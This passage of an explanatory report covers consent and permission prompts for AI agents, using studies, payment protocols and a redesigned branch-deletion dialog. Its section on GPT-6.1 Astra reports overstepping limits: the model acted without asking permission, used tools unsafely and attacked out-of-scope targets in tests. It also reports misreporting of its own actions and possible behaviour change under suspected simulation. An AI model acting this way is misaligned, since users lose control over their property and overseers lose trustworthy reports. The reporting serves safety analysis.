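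It matters more whether the person who clicked was entitled to decide. An agent can sometimes check this, for instance by reading a team's rule that authors delete their own branches. If it can't tell, it can delete the other branches, leave the colleague's six, and explain why. The colleague's interests are a reason not to treat the selection as an order, but they don't permit the agent to do more than the user selected.

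### Why a no should hold more firmly than a yes

People can refuse an action as carelessly as they approve one. An agent should still treat the two answers differently, because a mistaken refusal usually does less harm.

Anthropic instructs Claude to be more cautious about requests that unlock behaviour than about requests for restraint. Suppose a business allows Claude to swear in its app, and a message in the user's turn, presented as coming from the business, tells Claude not to. Claude can comply without checking who wrote the message, because it would do the same for a user. Similarly, when a user refuses an action in a dialog, the agent doesn't need proof that the user read the question carefully, since it was free to stop anyway. Anthropic applies related reasoning to its own requests that Claude pause or stop, arguing that stopping is rarely harmful and that being able to stop a model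 is an important safeguard.

Confirming a yes to an irreversible action can be worthwhile even when the yes very probably reflects what the user wants. Suppose that confirming takes the user ten seconds and that a mistaken deletion would take up eight hours of a colleague's time. If confirmation always caught the mistake, it would be worth asking whenever the chance that the yes didn't reflect what the user wanted was above about 1 in 2,900. If someone could undo the mistake in 30 seconds, that chance would have to be above one in three.

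Confirmations catch only some mistakes. If a second prompt caught about one in seven, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the threshold for the eight-hour loss would rise to about 1 in 400. Each extra prompt also makes people less attentive to later ones, which raises the threshold further. Checking is still worthwhile before serious, permanent losses, but a check that adds information, such as the number of branches on the server, is better than one that repeats "Are you sure?"

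*When does Claude's constitution count as governance* similarly argues that the evidence developers provide of their own controls should depend on how serious and reversible the consequences are. Ordinary logs may be enough for routine dialogue, but systems that change things in the world or act across institutions need stronger records. The same scale suits a user's approval. A single keypress is enough to approve renaming a file, which the user can easily undo, but not erasing a shared archive.

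Even clear and careful consent may not be enough when an action risks the worst outcomes. Anthropic's examples of what Claude should avoid include actions that "could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if someone asks for them. Taken literally, this could cover almost any permanent deletion, including one the user has every right to make. A more workable reading is that permission counts for less as the possible harm grows, especially harm to other people.

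A refusal also needs protection against repeated prompts. Suppose a user who wants to refuse has a 20% chance of clicking yes by mistake each time the agent asks. An agent that asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one yes. If the agent may keep asking until the user clicks yes and then act on that click, refusing gives the user very little protection. Crosley therefore advises security teams to treat repeated prompts as a possible route of attack, and developers to return a refusal to the agent with a specific reason and a safe alternative.

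An agent could reasonably ask again when something relevant has changed. If the user refused to deploy a program because its tests were failing, the agent can report that they now pass and ask again. The new question should refer to the earlier refusal so that the user realises that agreeing would reverse it. Rewording the same request, or splitting it into smaller ones, wouldn't count as a change.

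The answer that restricts the agent should hold firmly, whether the user picked "yes" or "no", because either word can be the cautious one. In reply to "Keep the backups?", "no" permits the deletion and "yes" prevents it, so a rule based on the word "no" would get this case backwards.

Stopping in the middle of a task can also do harm. If an agent has deleted an old database and is about to create its replacement, a refusal at that moment leaves the user with neither. The agent should still not proceed as if the user had agreed. It should explain that the task is half finished and offer to restore the old version. It would be better to ask earlier. Crosley recommends placing approval before the "commit point", where reversible work gives way to an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion, because a refusal after that point may no longer protect anything.

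### Who is responsible after a click?

A company could answer the colleague's complaint with a log showing that the programmer chose "Delete merged branches". Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why such an answer might be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

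One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The programmer in the branch case made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale, because the dialog left out the server.

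Formal rules can widen the gap between control and responsibility, as they do in aviation. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software does much of the flying. For certification, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency, yet people are bad at taking over suddenly. A company may reason the same way about permission prompts, concluding that its software worked and the user made the mistake because the harness displayed the prompt and the user clicked yes.

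Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had entered the commands that triggered the fault, but the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the machine had displayed an error suggesting it had delivered no dose, so the technicians couldn't have known what it had done. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. After an agent's mistake, a user may be in a worse position than the technicians were, because a log can show the user's click within minutes, while it could take much longer to work out what the dialog had left out.

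Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few well-known accidents also can't show how often operators get too much of the blame. Unlike plant operators, many users of AI agents choose the software, benefit from its speed and can change its settings. A programmer who reads a colleague's name on six branches and deletes them anyway can't blame the interface. The idea of a crumple zone helps identify people who are blamed for more than they could control, but it doesn't excuse everyone who clicks.

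Jenkins and colleagues offer a more detailed test. They argue that a person "in the loop" provides effective oversight only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating or correcting a problem. The programmer could have stopped the deletion before clicking, but probably not afterwards. They didn't know that the agent would touch the server, may not have had authority over the colleague's work, and had no obvious way to escalate the question. They are responsible for choosing to delete something, and perhaps for saving the broad `git *` rule, but that is far less than being responsible for the colleague's loss.

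Several other parties contributed. The developer decided what a dialog must show, the model wrote the option, and the employer may have let agents delete shared branches. Jenkins and colleagues note that when several parties contribute, it is hard to identify who controlled a decision, and that someone other than the user may own the logs needed to find out.

A careless click can make the user partly responsible without reducing the developer's responsibility for a misleading dialog. This matters because, as Elish warns, people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights, and a user who remembers clicking yes may never ask whether the question was fair.

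### Limits and the models that ignore them

Treating a selection as a limit protects the user only if something makes the agent keep to it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October, partly because the model was poor at staying within such limits. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, relied on external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

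Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, alongside this failure, the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A model rewarded for persistence in training can treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the failure and train the same underlying model with rewards for the right behaviour.

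These articles all draw on the Journal's reporting, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and they give little detail. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. None of the articles describes a case in which a user clicked "no" and the model went ahead. The reported problem was mostly that the model didn't ask, so the user would have had no selection for it to respect.

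Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra bear more directly on limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In some of them, the model attacked simulated targets after the testers had told it that anything they hadn't listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second reason treats the lack of a prohibition as permission, which is the opposite of the testers' rule.

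The institute's tests show that a capable model can recognise a limit and still cross it, so a clearer dialog would not be enough on its own. However, the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so the results don't measure how often the released product ignores its users' limits.

A harness can block an unapproved action without relying on the model to hold back. It can also keep its own record of what ran, which is important if the model's account may be false. But a harness can enforce only what someone has turned into a rule. If the programmer picks "Only list them" and the saved `git *` rule still allows deletions, the answer doesn't change the rule, and the branches survive only if the model follows the answer.

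## Which interface designs make a click better evidence of consent?

A click is good evidence of consent if people rarely click yes to things they would object to. Anthropic's testers clicked yes to most dangerous commands, but they were looking at ordinary permission prompts. A better prompt, a decision made at another time, or a record the user signs might give better evidence of consent.

### Showing what an action adds up to

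*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the November 2026 paper with the supplier invoice example, also reports a test of an approval screen designed for such cases. The screen quotes the user's original restriction ("summary totals only"). Below that, it shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's actions, not its description of them. Just above the buttons, one statement links the pending action to the earlier steps: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The user can open the events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

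The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Each person approved or refused 12 proposals involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, six of which broke the user's restrictions. One group saw the new screen's facts as a chronological log, so the researchers could separate the effect of better organisation from that of more information.

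| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

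Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts rather than from organising them, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After adjusting for factors such as task type and length, the researchers estimate that the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The intervals for comprehension and legitimate approvals also include no difference. The new screen saved about five seconds, and the interval for that estimate only just excludes no difference.

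By these figures, an approval cut the odds that a proposal was unsafe by 40% with the short description and by 72% with the consequence screen. The same calculation for Anthropic's testers gave a cut of about 11%. If 1% of proposals were unsafe, an approval would lower the chance to 0.6% with the short description and 0.3% with the consequence screen. A refusal was no more informative with the consequence screen, because people also refused more of the legitimate proposals.

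Real users would probably do worse. Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone approving their fortieth harmless command. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and only 20 people used each screen. They also found no improvement over the log when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the new screen.

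The statement above the buttons also creates a risk. It was always correct in the study, but the software that would produce such statements missed about 11% of violations in the researchers' tests. A user who has learned to rely on the statement might then approve a violation that a reader of the full log would have caught. The researchers suggest testing this by showing people deliberately wrong summaries.

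The consequence screen also took about 17 seconds longer than the short description. That would add less than three minutes a day for ten prompts but nearly an hour and a half for 300, so a design like this only suits actions that matter.

### Deciding before the agent starts

Users could instead set rules in advance, when no task is waiting for their answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, tests this approach. In August 2026, 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

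One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user for a decision, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
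|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that wrote its own rules had the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant.

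The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Such a rule postpones the decision until the agent is about to act, when people tended to say yes. For private information, "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach without blocking anything the tasks required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but doesn't decide what the agent may do.

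It is less clear why people in this group approved so much more of the overreach they were asked about. Part of the gap may arise because only people who had chosen "ask" saw the prompts, and those who had chosen "never" might have refused. That can't explain all of it. Of the 31 people in the group who were asked about the lounge pass, 19 approved it. Even if the four who weren't asked had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who had to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful, though the study can't show this.

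Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. Yan measured overreach against the assigned task, but someone who approves a lounge pass has arguably authorised it, even if the task didn't call for one. The participants were also spending imaginary money. Still, the rules brought outcomes no closer to participants' previously stated preferences than automated review did, and people in all three groups reported feeling in control. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system works.

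Yan's suggestions include previewing the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to the user, and offering narrower rules based on a pattern of answers. In the branch case, the rule "never delete a branch on the server that someone else created" would protect the colleague's six branches before any prompt appeared. A rule against all deletions would be of little use to someone who wants old branches deleted.

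### Is a predicted yes consent?

If most answers follow a pattern, software might be able to supply them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, they decided whether the assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. They could choose "always", "never", or a yes or no for that one time.

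The researchers then built a system to predict these answers. They gave a language model some of a person's earlier decisions, details such as their age and attitude to privacy, and predictions based on the answers of people who had decided similarly.

The system matched 85.1% of the answers in the test. It wrongly predicted a yes for 15.2% of the refusals and a no for 14.8% of the permissions. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests. It did much worse on some sensitive data, matching only 59.1% of answers about payment details, where it mostly erred towards refusing.

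These results look weaker against a simple baseline. About 69% of the decisions in the test granted permission, so a program that approved every request would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. It needed a few answers from the user to beat the baseline, though unlike the baseline it did refuse some requests.

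The test also left out the hardest answers, because Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" decisions, which made up less than half of the total. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" has explicitly declined to decide about future requests, and a system trained without such answers can't learn when a person wants to be asked.

Even a perfect prediction would reproduce people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, so the system would learn to share unnecessary data on their behalf.

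Software doesn't obtain a user's consent by predicting that they would say yes. Dougherty holds that consent requires behaviour, and a user whose answer the software predicts hasn't done anything. Even if consent is a state of mind, being likely to waive an objection if asked is different from having waived it. The predictions also draw partly on the answers of similar users, which are at most weak evidence of what this user has permitted.

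Users can, however, knowingly hand these decisions to a predictor, much as a patient can authorise a doctor to make treatment decisions. They would then be consenting to the delegation, and only as far as they understood it. Someone who agrees after being told that the system "learns your preferences" has consented to less than someone who was told that it wrongly shares data in about one in seven of the cases they would refuse. Users would also need a way to correct the predictor, and Michael and Roesner found that two systems that learn from users' decisions lacked one.

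Predicting that a user would refuse a request raises fewer problems than predicting that they would approve it. If the system blocks a request and tells the user, the worst result is usually an interruption. An agent could therefore use predictions to decide what to refuse or what to ask about, and leave approval to the user. Wu and colleagues expect people to stay involved where the system is unsure.

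### Signing for a purchase

Payment systems need a record that a merchant and a bank can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent proves its authority with two cryptographically signed digital documents called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it.

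When the user is present, the process works roughly like this:

1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. The user sees the final purchase there and approves it, which produces the signed mandates.
4. The merchant checks that the mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the checkout it signed. If anyone has changed the price or an item, the fingerprints won't match.

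A user who will be away when the agent makes a purchase signs "open" mandates that set conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must state its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or another identity check. Once the agent finds tickets, it signs the final mandates with its own key, which the open mandates name. The merchant then checks that the purchase meets the user's conditions. If the request is too vague, the merchant can require the user to come back and confirm.

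AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also prohibits agents from reusing one unless the earlier attempt was rejected, to prevent two purchases on a single approval.

A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with the right key approved the exact content signed and that nobody has altered it since. In a dispute over a €140 fare that became €165, the signature could show which price the user had approved. The European rule on payment authentication has a similar effect, although an open mandate may set only a maximum price.

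The specification also claims that the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That seems too strong, because a signature can show what the trusted surface was supposed to display, but a person can sign without reading it as easily as they can click. UCP, a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, describes stored mandates as "evidence of user consent". Mandates are good evidence of what the user approved, but much weaker evidence of how well the user understood it.

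The signature may not come from the user's own key. AP2 lets merchants rely instead on a list of trusted agent providers, and the record then seems to depend partly on the provider's claim that the user approved.

The agent also writes the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should work out what the user wants. An agent that misunderstands the request could obtain a valid signature for the wrong purchase. Having the agent repeat the purchase back gives the user a chance to catch the mistake. Some conditions are also hard to check. AP2 requires each type of condition to come with a procedure that ordinary code can follow, which is easy for "no more than $1,000" but much harder for "near the main stage". If nobody can define the second condition precisely, the signed mandate may leave it out.

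### Cheaper changes and what they cost

Showing fewer prompts saves time, but it may not make people read the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's study, the group with automated review saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and still approved slightly more of the same overreach, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about fatigue over weeks. For now, the best reason to cut prompts is that most of them are about things nobody would refuse.

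Users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, but one review at the start can't cover what the agent discovers later. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. The design they preferred may not be the one that best helps them catch mistakes. Approving a plan would also be better evidence of consent if the harness limited the agent to the files listed in the plan and asked again before it touched any others.

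For actions that can't be undone, Cloudscape recommends extra friction. If the action affects one resource, the user types a confirmation phrase, and the "Allow" button stays disabled until the phrase matches. If it affects several, the dialog lists them in a warning. Cloudscape advises against using both at once, although its own example, with three databases, appears to do so. Requiring a typed phrase prevents a stray mouse click or an idle timer from approving the action. It does less to prevent approval out of habit, since someone who types "delete" ten times a day will soon do it without thinking. Typing the name of the resource should work better, because the name changes each time. These recommendations are design advice, not test results, and typing takes the user perhaps ten seconds each time.

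Cloudscape also advises designers not to preselect the approve button for risky actions, and to cancel a request that the user never answers. The agent should then report what didn't happen, for example "This request expired. Nothing was deployed." At worst, the agent has to ask again. An approval should expire too, because one given on Monday may no longer fit the project on Thursday.

An undo option makes a mistaken click less harmful, but it doesn't make the click better evidence of what the user wanted. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This treats silence as permission, as Claude Code's July timer did, so it is acceptable only if the user has agreed to work that way and can actually reverse the result. Users also need to know in advance whether an action can be reversed, and the practitioners' study recommends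 making this clearer.

### Rewriting the branch prompt

The original dialog asked "How should I clean up the branches?" and recommended "Delete merged branches". To write a better one, the agent first has to look at the 14 merged branches on the programmer's machine and the 23 on the shared server. Suppose it finds that a colleague called Priya created six of those on the server and the programmer created the other 17. The new question could read:

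> **You asked me to "clean up old branches". Which merged branches should I delete?**
>
> 1. **None yet.** Show me all 37, with owners and dates.
> 2. **14 on this computer.** Nothing on the shared server changes.
> 3. **31 that are mine.** This deletes the 14 on this computer and 17 on the shared server. The whole team will lose those 17. Priya's 6 stay.

No option is marked as recommended, and pressing 1 by reflex deletes nothing. The old 90-day option is gone because it could have included unfinished work. No option covers Priya's branches, because the programmer may not have the right to approve deleting them. The agent can suggest asking her.

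The first two options need nothing more. If the user picks the third, the harness should show a permission prompt before anything happens on the server, even if a saved `git *` rule would normally let the command through:

> **Delete 31 branches, 17 of them from the shared server?**
>
> You asked me to "clean up old branches" and chose "31 that are mine".
>
> Your teammates will no longer find the 17 branches on the server. I saved a list of each branch's latest version so you can restore any of them.
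>
> **Show all 31 branches**
>
> **Cancel** | **Leave the server alone** | **Delete these 31**
>
> If you don't answer within an hour, this request expires and nothing is deleted.

The middle button follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. "Cancel" stops this deletion, while "Leave the server alone" also tells the agent not to try another way. The approval should cover only the current versions of the 31 branches, so the harness keeps any branch that changes before the deletion and asks again.

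| Branches | Old wording: "Delete merged branches" | New wording: "Delete these 31" |
|---|---|---|
| 14 on the programmer's machine | Covered | Covered |
| 17 of the programmer's on the server | Unclear | Covered |
| Priya's 6 on the server | Probably not covered, though the label fits them | Excluded |
| Any that change after the user answers | Unclear | Excluded until the agent asks again |

The user doesn't have to type a confirmation, because the branches' changes are already in the main version and the saved list should make the branches fairly easy to restore. If the agent proposed deleting a branch with unmerged work, it would be worth having the user type the branch's name.

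The user still has to read the number, the words "shared server" and the sentence about teammates, and should open the list if they might want to keep any of the branches. Someone who clicks "Delete these 31" without doing any of this has given better evidence of consent than a click in the old dialog would, but may be just as surprised by the result.

The prompt also can't include what the agent failed to find. A colleague may be building on one of the programmer's 17 branches, or a nightly test may depend on it, and the branch's name and history might not show this. The programmer might know, and an extra line asking "Does anyone else use these?" would take a few seconds to read and could remind them.
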